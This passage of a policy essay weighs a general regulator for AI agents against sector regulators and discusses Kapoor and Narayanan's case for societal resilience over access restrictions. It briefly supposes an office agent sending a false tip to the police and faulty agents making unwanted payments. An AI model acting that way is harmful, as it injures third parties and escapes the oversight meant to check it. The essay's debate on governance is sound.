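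One argument for a separate regime is that a single agent can work in several sectors. An office agent might pay an invoice, summarise an employee's medical certificate and fill in a government form. Three regulators could each examine one of these tasks without any of them checking how long the agent ran unsupervised. If the agent sent a false tip to the police, that would fall outside all three remits. Sector regulators would also repeat one another's work, since many agents share the same few underlying models.

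However, a general regime would have trouble setting its limits, and autonomy certificates alone would not solve that problem. A single authority would have to choose between one rule for all agents, which would suit few of them, and separate rules for each use, which would recreate sector law inside a new agency.

Dividing the work between a single technical body and the sector regulators seems better than giving it all to either. Aviation authorities certify engines separately from the aircraft that use them. Similarly, the technical body could assess the underlying models, set common rules for identities and logs, and collect incident reports from every sector. Sector regulators would then decide what an agent may do in their field and how often it may fail. The technical body would also need responsibility for harms that no sector regulator covers.

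A different argument is that governments should spend less effort controlling AI systems and more helping society cope with their failures. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) support a range of defences, but they call resilience the most neglected and want to make it central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so preventing access cannot be the main protection.

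*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, by Kapoor and Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the fuller case for resilience, which it defines as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions on releases gain little time. Enforcing them for longer would require licences and controls on open models, and all of these restrictions could fail if one breakthrough made training cheap. When computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage, the main response was to patch software faster and pay people to report flaws, not to restrict access to computers.

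Kapoor and Narayanan's essay is about people who misuse AI, and it exposes a gap in any approval scheme, because a criminal with an openly available model will not apply for a certificate or accept a spending limit. The argument has less force against limits on a company's own agent. Kapoor and Narayanan object most to precautionary rules that burden people who are not directly responsible for the harm and that bypass normal lawmaking. If a legislature required the wholesaler to cap its agent's payments, the rule would come through normal lawmaking and would restrict the business that chose to use the agent.

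Some measures protect against both errors and deliberate misuse. For example, a bank's one-day delay on payments to new accounts limits the damage from a faulty agent, a criminal's agent or a clerk's mistake, and the bank doesn't need to know which one requested the payment.

Resilience costs money, and the people who pay for it often gained nothing from the technology. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that schools, hospitals and small government agencies are poorly defended, and that governments have so far invested little in helping them. A police department can add checks to its tip form, but it would be paying to guard against other people's agents. Lawmakers could recover some of that money from the companies that develop and operate the agents.
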